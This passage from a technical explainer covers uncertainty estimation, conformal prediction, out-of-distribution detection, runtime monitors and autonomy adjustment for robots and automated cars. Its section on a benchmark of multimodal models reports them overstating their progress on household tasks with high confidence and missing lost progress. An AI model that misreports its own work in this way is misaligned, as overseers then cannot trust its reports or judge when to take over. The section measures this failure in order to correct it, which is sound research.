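Whether a car needs calibration or good ranking depends on how it uses the score. The Bayesian network in the van and crossing example multiplied an 80% chance of a pedestrian by a 5% chance of hard braking, so the 80% had to be accurate. A car that uses the score only to pick out its most doubtful decisions and hand them over needs good ranking but not calibration.

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

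A network's output can be uncertain because the data is noisy, which researchers call "aleatoric" uncertainty, or because the network hasn't learned enough, which they call "epistemic" uncertainty. A pedestrian seen through a wet lens is hard to recognise because the blurred image doesn't contain enough information, and more training data won't change that. A kangaroo in bright sunshine is hard to recognise, even in a clear image, if the network never learned to identify one. More training data can reduce this second kind of uncertainty.

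A network can learn to estimate the noise. The detector in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) outputs a variance along with the position of each edge of the box it draws around an object. Its training penalises errors less where the variance is large, but also penalises large variances, so the detector does best when it outputs large variances only where its errors tend to be large. Earlier work with this method found that the variance was related to distance, image quality and how much of the object was hidden. Estimating the variance takes only one pass through the network.

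Engineers usually estimate a network's ignorance by comparing several predictions for the same input. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs an image through the network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. An ensemble uses several networks that engineers train separately from different random starting points. Suppose three runs put the chance of a pedestrian at 90%, 50% and 10% for one image, and at 50% every time for another. The average is 50% for both images, but the disagreement over the first suggests ignorance, while the agreement on the second suggests that the image itself is ambiguous.

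Both methods require a lot of computation. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, thirty passes in a row take 0.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time. Ries and colleagues consider this computational load a serious obstacle for detectors that have to work in real time.

Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of ignorance. Three networks trained on the same pictures of deer may all call the kangaroo a deer. And a single machine's outputs can vary for good reasons. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes robots that choose actions by sampling from a learned distribution, so their choices can vary greatly from one moment to the next. Such a robot, with two equally good routes round a box, may go left in one sample and right in another without being uncertain about anything that matters.

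### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper, a method from Fraunhofer IESE, estimates a network's error rate from its current operating conditions, without changing the network. Engineers label test images with factors such as rain, darkness and blur, and an algorithm splits the images into groups with similar error rates. In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports a cautious upper bound on that group's error rate. For example, if the network was wrong on 30 of 1,000 test images taken in heavy rain at night, the bound at 95% confidence is about 4%. The wrapper also checks whether the conditions are among those the engineers planned for.

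An inspector can follow this reasoning more easily than the spread of thirty dropout runs. But the wrapper gives every image in a group the same estimate. On a clear afternoon, it would give the low error rate for clear afternoons even if there were a kangaroo in the road.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reports a range of answers instead of a level of confidence, and makes the range wide enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose a network estimates how far away a pedestrian is, and engineers want ranges that are right 90% of the time. In the simplest version, they take 99 images that the network has not trained on, measure the size of its error on each, and pick the 90th smallest. The rank is 90% of 100, which is one more than the number of images. If that error is 3 metres, the car extends every new estimate by 3 metres in both directions, so "20 metres" becomes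 "17 to 23 metres".

Written generally, with *C*(*X*) for the range the method gives for an input *X*, *Y* for the true answer, and α for the accepted rate of misses, the guarantee is

P( *Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) ) ≥ 1 − α

If the new image is the same sort as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This proof holds however accurate the network is, but a bad network has large errors and so gets wide ranges.

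The guarantee assumes that the new image resembles the calibration images. Technically, the images must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. If the 99 calibration images come from dry days and the new one from a wet night, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the output shows this. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested the standard method on changing mixtures of 26 domains and found that it fell short of its target in some of them. A version built for the worst mixture met the target everywhere, but its ranges were far wider than necessary.

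A shift in the data can be harmless by chance. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicts the paths of road users. Its ranges were calibrated to be right 90% of the time for slow road users, but they were right 99.8% of the time for fast ones, because fast vehicles mostly go straight. The paper treats this as evidence that the guarantee is robust, arguing that exchangeable data need not be identically distributed. This is wrong, because exchangeable data are data whose order makes no difference, and such data must all follow the same distribution. Ranges calibrated on fast vehicles might well be too narrow for slow ones, which turn and stop more.

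Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average. If the ranges are right 95% of the time on dry days and 45% of the time on wet ones, and one day in ten is wet, the overall rate is exactly 90%. Engineers can calibrate separately for wet and dry days, or for any other conditions they can list. But according to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), they can't get a guarantee for each individual input without degenerate ranges, such as one that includes every possible distance.

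Very high targets also need a lot of data. If ranges must be right 99.9% of the time and there are only 99 calibration images, the rule would have to use the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid range is infinite. A finite range requires at least 999 images. Collecting that many is manageable, but the risk limits discussed earlier involve events per millions of hours.

Ries and colleagues applied the method to boxes around objects in three sets of road images. A box has four coordinates. If each may be wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 40%, so the guarantee for the whole box is 60%. In their main tests, the enlarged boxes contained the whole object between 69% and 75% of the time. The boxes fit better when the researchers used the detector's noise estimate to widen the ranges for difficult objects and narrow them for easy ones.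 On the KITTI dataset, the average overlap with the true box rose from 75% to 80%, while the share of objects fully contained fell from 75% to 72%.

They also ran a detector on images from a different source than its training data, and the results were almost as good. But they appear to have calibrated the ranges on images from that new source, which a car entering unfamiliar conditions could not do. No calibration can help with a pedestrian the detector misses, because the method only puts margins around boxes the detector has drawn.

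### Acting or deferring

Once a machine has an uncertainty score *u* for each decision, the simplest way to use it is to set a threshold τ. If *u* ≤ τ, the machine acts on the network's output. Otherwise it defers, by waiting, asking a person or using some other fallback. Coverage is the share of decisions where the machine acts on the network's output. Lowering τ reduces coverage. If wrong outputs tend to have higher scores than correct ones, it also reduces the error rate among the decisions the machine still makes.

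In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied when this works, using three datasets in which a network has to recognise what a person is doing. On Ego4D, which has video from head-mounted cameras and 7 activities, the network was right 63.5% of the time. On iAssist, which has motion-sensor and eye-tracking data and 8 activities, it was right 96.5% of the time. On GTEA, which has 20 activities, it was right about 46% of the time.

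To find out how accurate a network must be before its uncertainty is useful, Gaus and colleagues trained one on between 5% and 70% of the data, three times for each amount. They called it competent once its uncertainty was related to its errors in all three runs, with little variation between them. This happened at an accuracy of about 33% on GTEA, 58% on Ego4D and 70% on iAssist. Below those levels, the network was almost as likely to be confident when wrong as when right. The levels are rough because the researchers tested only five amounts of training data, and they don't regard them as universal constants. Because the levels differ between datasets, engineers would have to repeat the test for every new task.

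Competence in this sense also doesn't guarantee that deferral helps. On GTEA the full network was well above the 33% mark, but when half the video frames were missing, a threshold meant to defer a fifth of its decisions did not reduce errors.

Gaus and colleagues then compared seven uncertainty scores: four simple formulas based on softmax, two based on Monte Carlo dropout with thirty passes, and one based on an ensemble of three networks. On Ego4D, all seven ranked errors about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.67. With thresholds set to give equal coverage, each of the other six scores led to the same decision as softmax entropy, to act or defer, in at least 97.8% of cases. The dropout and ensemble scores therefore offered almost no benefit on this task, despite needing more computation.

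The choice of threshold made a much bigger difference. Acting on every prediction gave an error rate of 36.5%, while acting on only the most confident 10% reduced it to 19.9%. The confidence ranking is still weak, since about one in five of the network's most confident answers was wrong.

They repeated the comparison in a simulation where a robot had to go left, right or straight on through a narrow passage. As they loosened the threshold and the robot acted on its own more often, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352. When the robot acted on its own equally often, the four scores they compared in the simulation led to nearly the same number of collisions. The simulation is highly artificial because it assigned the seven human activities to the three directions by an arbitrary numerical rule. It shows how wrong decisions lead to collisions, but its collision rates can't be used to estimate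 those of a real robot.

### What an error costs

To choose a threshold, engineers have to compare the cost of an error, *C*<sub>err</sub>, with the cost of a deferral, *C*<sub>def</sub>. Gaus and colleagues give the expected cost per decision as

*J*(τ) = *C*<sub>err</sub> × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + *C*<sub>def</sub> × (1 − Cov(τ))

where Cov is the coverage and Risk is the error rate among the decisions the machine takes. Suppose a deferral costs 1 and an error costs 10. On the Ego4D figures, always acting costs 10 × 0.365, or 3.65. Acting on the most confident 10% costs 10 × 0.199 × 0.1 for the errors and 0.9 for the deferrals, about 1.10 in total. If an error costs only half as much as a deferral, always acting is cheaper, at 0.18 against 0.91.

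| Cost of an error (deferral = 1) | Always act | Act on the most confident 10% | Always defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

In the last column, where an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, acting on only the most confident 10% of outputs is far better than always acting, but never acting is better still. An action is worth taking only if its chance of being wrong is below *C*<sub>def</sub>/*C*<sub>err</sub>, here 10%, and the network is wrong about twice that often even on its most confident outputs. For a car, injuring somebody is thousands of times worse than a short delay, so the network has to be extremely reliable before any threshold justifies acting on its output alone.

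The formula doesn't account for the chance that the fallback itself goes wrong. It assigns the same penalty to every deferral, whether the machine is a robot that can wait or a car in the middle lane of a motorway. When Gaus and colleagues replaced waiting with driving straight on as the fallback, costs and collisions rose substantially.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A threshold tuned on familiar data may not protect the machine from an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data on which the network trained. The two main kinds are covariate shift, where something like rain, fog or a faulty camera degrades the picture of a familiar object, and semantic shift, where the object itself is new, such as a kangaroo when the training data contained none.

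Gaus and colleagues tested a network's uncertainty score on recordings with missing frames and on unfamiliar activities. When they removed half the frames from the iAssist recordings, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.5%, but the score still separated errors from correct predictions well. They then left a fifth of the activities out of training and checked whether the network was less certain about those than about the ones it was trained on. The AUROC was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on Ego4D, which is no better than guessing on any of them and clearly worse on Ego4D. The network's average confidence on Ego4D was 74% for unfamiliar activities and 66% for familiar ones.

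The results differ because degrading a recording of a known activity weakens the evidence for the right class, which brings the percentages closer together, while an unknown activity may share movements and objects with a known one and match it strongly. Excluding the rarest activities instead of random ones raised the AUROC on Ego4D to 0.67. A fifth of seven activities is only one or two, so the figure depends heavily on which ones are excluded.

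Engineers can use a separate detector to flag unfamiliar inputs. It may measure how far a new image is from the training images, or how badly a network trained to reproduce familiar images reproduces the new one. Such a detector has to learn from familiar data alone, yet recognise anything unfamiliar. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically when an algorithm can approach the best possible detector as its training data grow. It generally can't if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a grey shape at dusk could be a large dog or a small kangaroo, and no amount of data about dogs would settle which. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

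Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection is learnable if there is a guaranteed minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector can accept every input that is closer than the gap to some training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill in the space. Without such a gap, a lack of overlap between the two kinds is not enough, because unfamiliar inputs could still lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Detection is still learnable in that case if the probability density of either kind varies smoothly.

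These conditions explain why detectors can do well on benchmarks that contrast very different sets of images but badly on a new animal. Kangaroos and deer may not be clearly separated, especially in the features computed by a network that was never trained to tell them apart.

### Tests on runways and roads

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the planned approach. The second compares each image's brightness, colour saturation and two other simple properties with those of the training images. The third raises an alarm if values inside the network fall outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

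The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were new to it. With all three monitors, the share of images with an uncaught error fell to 10.5%, but the monitors rejected another 31.1% of images on which the network had been right. Dario and colleagues say this is not good enough for safety-critical systems.

Halving the uncaught errors is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images to do it. Rejecting the same number at random would have left uncaught errors in 12.0% of all images, barely more than the 10.5% left by the monitors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted. Most of the benefit came from the internal monitor. The network was wrong on 38% of the images that this monitor rejected when used alone, nearly twice the base rate, while the other two monitors did little better than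 chance.

The results reversed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. With heavy random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The image monitor rejected every one, whereas the internal monitor caught only about one error in seventeen, presumably because the noise also disturbed the values it relies on. But the image monitor was far too strict. With mild noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too.

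Yatbaz and colleagues tested monitors on recordings of real driving. Their lidar detector missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car in about 15% of frames. The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at identifying these frames, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suggest this is because misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, where some other object is usually easy to see and gets a high score. A small network that monitors the detector's internal signals reached 0.704 using four frames, slightly better than 0.686 with one.

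About 150 of every 1,000 such frames contain a miss. If engineers set the best monitor to catch half of these, it raises about 76 correct alarms and 200 false ones. If they set it to catch 95%, it also raises an alarm on 76% of the frames without a miss, so the car's alarm would be on most of the time.

Some robot monitors score higher, but they predict whether a whole task will fail. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 0.862 for a real robot arm, based on only 20 failures. High scores on recordings also don't show whether acting on an alarm would make a system safer. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which compares monitors for a driving model that writes out its reasoning, acknowledges this limit in its own results.

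A weak monitor can still be useful if the car doesn't stop at every alarm. Before the car consults the monitor, the chance that the detector has missed somebody is 15%. At the setting that catches half the misses, that chance rises to about 27% after an alarm and falls to 11% without one. Hartsell and colleagues make similar graded adjustments in ReSonAte. A curve fitted to simulations converts their measure of how unfamiliar an image is into the steering network's chance of success, so a slightly strange image raises the estimated collision rate a little and a very strange one raises it a lot.

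## Predicting success or failure at a whole task

Suppose a household robot needs twenty actions to fetch a mop and clean up a spill. Each action works 98% of the time, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the job. The robot then succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>), much less often than an owner who saw only the 98% would expect.

The real figure may be higher, because a robot that drops the mop can pick it up again. Whether it does depends on its later choices, so a forecast for the whole task has to predict the machine's behaviour as well as the world's. Judging each step separately doesn't solve the problem because, as Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a long task usually has many valid solutions. Several actions may be right at the same step, and only the final outcome shows whether the attempt worked. Conditions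 also change during the task, so a forecast that was good at the start may be wrong ten minutes later.

### Machine self-confidence

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called factorized machine self-confidence. Its running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who doesn't know how the software works has to decide whether to send the truck.

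The software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of states (the positions of the truck and the gang), actions (such as turning left), the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and it gains 1,000 on arrival. A program called a solver then looks for a good policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

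Israelsen and colleagues divide the truck's self-confidence into five factors:

| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right goals? | Ambiguous instructions from the dispatcher |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the world? | A model that tracks positions too coarsely |
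| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough for this model? | Too little computation |
| Expected outcome assessment | Does the policy lead to acceptable results? | A tighter deadline or a long detour |
| Historical performance | How did similar tasks go? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Separating the factors helps because they have different remedies. For example, more computing time can improve a poor policy, but it can't add an escape route to a road network that has none.

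The paper works out two of the factors in full. For outcome assessment, the software runs its policy many times in simulation and records the total reward *z* of each run. The user sets a minimum acceptable result, *z*\*. The software then calculates the average amount by which runs exceed this minimum, *U*, and the average amount by which they fall short, *L*:

*U* = E[max(*z* − *z*\*, 0)]

*L* = E[max(*z*\* − *z*, 0)]

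score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If half the runs end 25 points above the minimum and half end 5 points below it, *U* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5, and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67.

With the minimum set at zero, the truck has to escape the gang and arrive within ten steps. In one typical case, the software ran the best possible policy 10,000 times, and the gang caught the truck slightly more often than not. The score was therefore negative. The roads and starting positions made the task hard even for the best policy, which a dispatcher needs to know before sending the truck.

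Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a moderately positive score may reflect likely small gains combined with very unlikely large losses. Suppose one robot gains 10 points in 999 runs out of 1,000 and loses 1,000 points in the other. A second robot gains 10 points in 91% of runs and loses 10 in the rest. Both score about 0.82, even if the first robot's loss stands for a death and the second's for a late delivery. Israelsen and colleagues suggest several remedies, including raising the distances from the minimum to a higher power. Squaring them changes the first robot's score to −0.82 and leaves the second's at 0.82. They also suggest scoring each kind of outcome separately, which fits better with the separate budgets for each severity described earlier.

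The solver quality factor compares the rewards the truck's policy earns in simulation with those a trusted reference solver would earn. Running the reference solver on every new task would be too slow, so the software uses a learned model to predict the solver's results.

Both scores depend on the truck's own model of the world. If bad weather disrupts the roadside sensors that track the gang, and the model leaves this out, every simulated run leaves it out too and the score stays high.

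### What operators do with a robot's forecast

Israelsen and colleagues do not include tests with people, but other papers do. In one of them, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could steer the robot, let it drive itself, or abort the task. Debris could knock the self-driving robot off course, and falling into a crater meant failure. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already explored.

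In some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations beforehand and reported its outcome score in words, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Participants failed significantly less often with these reports than without them. They also aborted more often, so some of the avoided failures were probably tasks they gave up. Aborting could be sensible, because participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 3 for aborting but all 5 for failing. If the robot did all the driving, aborting left them with more points on average than continuing whenever the chance of failure was above 60%.

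The reports slightly increased how much participants said they trusted the robot, but the increase was not statistically significant. The robot's driving had a large effect on trust. However, people left more of the driving to the robot when it reported higher confidence. This change in behaviour is the more useful result, because a general rise in trust would be a poor goal when an accurate report should lower people's trust in a robot that is about to fail.

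The experiment doesn't show how much the accuracy of the reports mattered. Some participants received random reports, but the researchers excluded these cases from the statistical test that compared failures with and without a report. Part of the benefit could have come from the reports reminding people to pay attention, whether or not the reports were accurate.

### Keeping the forecast up to date

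The participants got their forecast before the robot moved, but in a search for survivors after a disaster, falling debris could make such a forecast useless within minutes. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) therefore had the robot compare its observations with its model's predictions as it drove. It repeated the full forecast only when an observation was surprising, because repeating it constantly would take too much computation.

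The robot measures surprise with an index, which is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will have covered 10 metres by now, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and it has covered only 9. In a normal distribution, about 5% of results are less likely than this, so the index is about 0.05. The robot calculates an index for each quantity it monitors and takes the lowest. If that falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position and sends the operator a new report. The new report may be more favourable than the last, since a surprise can mean the task has become easier.

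A lower threshold saves computation but misses smaller changes. At a threshold of 0.05, even a perfectly accurate model would trigger a new forecast at about 5% of steps if the robot monitored one quantity, and at about 14% if it monitored three independent ones. In simulated and real navigation tests, the index responded to unexpected observations. The researchers also showed in a small demonstration how a supervisor could use the updated reports to adjust the robot's autonomy.

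*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a robot's predictions turn out over time, whereas a surprise index measures the present moment. The robot plans using a world model, a learned network that predicts what will happen next, and its errors can compound the further ahead it predicts. Each time the planner relies on a prediction, the software stores it and later marks it right or wrong. The software groups the results by operating conditions, location and how far ahead the prediction reached, and uses a broader group if there are fewer than 25 results. When a prediction's estimated chance of being right is too low, the robot takes another look or plans less far ahead.

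In ten repetitions of a manipulation test, the predictions the robot used failed 4.8 percentage points less often when it chose which ones to refuse in this way than when it refused the same number at random. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 8.7 points, so the benefit may be small. On a real robot arm, new failures lowered a previously good record enough for the robot to refuse the next prediction before acting on it.

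A model's record also depends on how close a prediction must be to count as right. When a robot pushes an object, the object's final position varies by about 3.4 centimetres because of contact noise. Li and colleagues found that with a tolerance of 2.5 centimetres, an otherwise accurate model would fail about half the time.

### Learning how much autonomy people will allow

An operator who takes over from a robot gives it information about where it needs help. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use this information in planning. Their main example has four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the second, the robot asks for approval before acting. At the third, it acts under the supervision of a person who can override it. At the highest, it acts alone.

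The robot learns how likely a person is to approve, refuse or override each action in each situation, and plans the cheapest way to reach its goal, including the cost of human help. Suppose getting a person to open a door costs 10, asking for approval costs 3, and opening the door itself costs the robot 1. If the person refuses, the robot has to get help anyway. With a 20% chance of refusal, the expected cost of asking is

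3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.8

so the robot should ask. With a 90% chance of refusal, the cost is 12.1, and the robot should call for help straight away.

An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use in each situation. The robot needs a person's permission to add a level, so it can't try out more autonomy on its own. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) formally requires the robot's plan to minimise expected cost without ever using a level that the profile forbids.

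Basich and colleagues simulated a delivery robot on a campus with busy crossings and doors it wasn't always allowed to open. The robot made the same delivery repeatedly. On the first trip, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By trip 150, it no longer asked, and did 87.5% of the actions alone and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to learn this, and about 375 when the deliveries varied.

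They also simulated a car that has to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. The car can wait for approval before pulling out. Once it is in the other lane, stopping to wait is no longer safe, so the remaining options are human control and supervised driving. If the forecast comes only after the car has pulled out, the safest form of help may therefore no longer be available.

The robot is proven to eventually find the optimal level of autonomy for every situation if it keeps encountering them all, the person's responses follow a stable pattern, and the person permits each intermediate level. But "competence" here means the optimal level given how the person responds, and Basich and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't measure the robot's underlying abilities. An overly trusting supervisor can teach the robot to act alone where it shouldn't, and a nervous one can keep a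 capable robot waiting.

The robot also has to perceive whatever explains the person's answers. If it can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, a supervisor's consistent answers will look random to it. It will then end up with less autonomy than it could safely use.

### How current models judge their own progress

Many newer robots plan and report on their work using multimodal models, which are large neural networks that take in images and text. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, tested how accurately eight such models judge their own performance. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each controlled a simulated agent in 100 tasks, most of them household chores, ranging from simple movements to sequences such as mopping up a stain and then sitting down.

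The researchers deliberately made some actions fail. A door might not respond, the agent might drop an object, or the lights might come back on after the agent switched them off. These failures produced no error message, but the next image and the accompanying text record usually showed the result. About half of the 800 runs had no injected failures, and the average was just under one per run.

Before each task, the model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet. At every step it reported which requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had led to progress, no change or a loss, and what final result it now predicted. After the task, it assessed what it had achieved. The model gave a confidence level with every report, and the researchers checked each report against the simulator's record.

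Late in a task, all eight models overstated their progress, by between 10.6 and 22.0 percentage points. They were more accurate early on, when "nothing done yet" is usually the right answer. Later, some requirements are met and others aren't, and the model has to check whether its latest action worked and whether its earlier achievements still hold. Seven models became less confident then, but their accuracy fell more than their confidence did. Gemini's average confidence stayed above 96% throughout.

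The models often missed it when the agent lost progress it had already made. In one run, DeepSeek correctly reported progress when the agent picked up a mop, but reported no change when the agent then dropped it, with 99% confidence both times. In another run, a model concluded from the agent's empty hand that it had eaten a piece of bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level had not changed.

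They also reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One agent that was supposed to eat bread ate an aubergine, and the model reported this as progress with 96% confidence. Confusing objects in this way accounted for 71.3% of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the most common reason was that the agent had acted on a relevant object without meeting the task's conditions. These shares are less certain than the other results because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, categorized the errors.

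Such mistakes also affect the forecast of the final result. When a model revised its forecast while falsely reporting progress, its predicted completion rose by 30.6 points on average and its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

The models' forecasts nevertheless improved during the tasks, starting at nearly complete success and gradually falling towards the actual result. The models changed a forecast in only 12.5% of steps, but on average these changes made every model's forecasts much more accurate. All eight models were also more accurate when judging a finished task than when predicting it. But their confidence rose as well, and their calibration error after the task was still between 9.2% and 35.4%.

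### Useful rankings from wrong probabilities

An overconfident model can still be more confident in its correct judgements than in its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, where 50% is no better than guessing. They pooled the confidence reports from all tasks and calculated a score for each model and type of judgement. The scores ranged from 53%, for Gemini's judgements of whether its last action had changed anything, to 93%, for Terra's judgements of its current progress.

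Suppose a robot makes 100 reports, all with a stated confidence above 90%, and 30 of them are wrong. Its owner has time to check 20. Checking at random would catch about 6 errors and leave 24. If the 20 least confident reports contain 14 of the errors, checking those instead leaves 16. This works even though the stated confidences are too high, as long as reports at 92% are wrong more often than reports at 97%.

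To compare its risk with a fixed limit, though, the robot needs accurate probabilities, so Yang and colleagues tried a simple correction. If *q* is the stated confidence, the corrected value is

*q*′ = σ(*a* logit(*q*) + *b*)

where logit(*q*) is the logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*), σ turns the result back into a probability, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to past results. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, stated confidences of 99%, 96% and 90% become 93%, 76% and 55%. As with temperature scaling, the order stays the same.

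They fitted the correction on some tasks and tested it on others. Calibration error fell for every model and every type of report. For judgements made after the task, it fell to between 8.6% and 13.9%. DeepSeek's error fell from 35.4% to 13.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5's error was already the lowest and hardly changed.

For Gemini's judgements of its last action, the correction cut the calibration error from 20.4% to 0.03% by moving all the confidence values into a narrow band around the model's average accuracy. Like the network that outputs a 10% chance of a pedestrian for every image, the model was then well calibrated but nearly useless for finding mistakes.

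Like conformal prediction, the correction is reliable only in conditions similar to those used to fit it, so a robot in a home where actions fail more often would need new results to refit it.

### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara tried to improve the forecast itself by rewarding a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, for accurate confidence. The model played text-based games in which it had to complete household tasks, and at each step it stated its chance of eventual success. The basic reward for a stated confidence *c* was

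1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 90% earns only 0.43. The model attempted each task six times, and the result of each attempt served as the label for all its steps.

In ALFWorld, one of these games, the model's calibration error fell from 42% to between 5% and 12%, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from the model learning that it usually failed. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and training cut its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The first three steps of each attempt give better evidence of learning. Among the tenth of these steps where the model was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with 20% for all early steps.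 The model's success rate hardly changed.

Hathidara then examined what the model had learned. A confidence score can separate successes from failures because some tasks are easier than others, because one attempt is going better than another, or because failing attempts tend to run longer. The last effect is strong enough that, on recorded games, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments.

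Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to remove the effect of task difficulty. In ALFWorld, training did not clearly improve the model's ability to tell these attempts apart. The model had learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but not which of its attempts were going wrong. In a second game, TextWorld, training improved this ability in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

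Someone deciding which jobs to give a robot needs to know which tasks are too hard for it, but a supervisor deciding whether to take over halfway through a task needs to know whether that attempt is failing. The training improved predictions about individual attempts much less than predictions about which tasks are too hard.

### Judging skills in an unfamiliar place

A robot in a new building has no record of results there to learn from, but it can at least check whether it has the equipment a task requires. *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot's planning software a text file that describes the robot's body, sensors, controls and software functions, and lists what is unknown. On the paper's simulated robot, for example, a success message from the gripper means only that its fingers moved as ordered. The robot has no sensor that can confirm it is still holding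 the object, so the file records this as unknown. The planning software therefore has a reason to look for other evidence before it counts the object as picked up.

They asked an AI coding agent to write a program that would make the robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With the file, the agent produced a working program in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the file, the agent used up its 110 minutes and failed all 19 attempts. Each condition was run only once, in simulation, so chance may explain part of the gap. The comparison also didn't measure how often the agent correctly refused a task the robot couldn't do.

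## Bringing the risk down: slowing, restricting, stopping

A household robot that predicts it will fail can usually put down what it is holding and wait for help. A car is already moving when its estimated risk passes the limit, so it may have only seconds to respond, and every response carries some risk.

### From wider margins to a full stop

Engineers can rank the responses by how much they restrict the machine. For the car with the wet lens, the range might look like this:

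| Response | What the car does in the rain | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider margins | Stays 35 metres behind the van ahead instead of 20 | Some road space |
| Lower speed | Drives at 40 km/h instead of 50 | Three minutes on a 10-kilometre trip |
| Fewer manoeuvres | No longer overtakes or turns across oncoming traffic | Some routes |
| Simpler controller | Lets basic software keep it in its lane and brake for obstacles | Complicated junctions |
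| Human help | Asks a remote operator about a way round a flooded lane | Time |
| Stopping | Pulls over | The trip |

If a response near the top of the table brings the risk under the limit, the car doesn't need one lower down. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles allows this approach. Its definition of a "control strategy" includes temporary speed limits, collision avoidance, remote help and stopping. The car has to stop if a fault prevents it from driving, but only has to respond safely to a fault that doesn't significantly affect its performance.

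Designers can work out many restrictions in advance. Wittmann, Wang and Lienkamp, in *Definition and identification of system boundaries of highly automated driving*, suggest checking, for each traffic scenario, whether the system can handle it or the remaining risk is at least acceptably low. If neither is true, the engineers add a boundary that excludes the scenario. One of their examples is a top speed that depends on the road's grip. Suppose a car can see 40 metres ahead and its brakes respond after half a second. On a dry road, where it slows by 7 metres per second every second, it can stop within that distance from about 73 km/h. The limit falls to about 64 km/h on a wet road, where the car slows by 5, and to about 42 km/h on snow, where it slows by 2.

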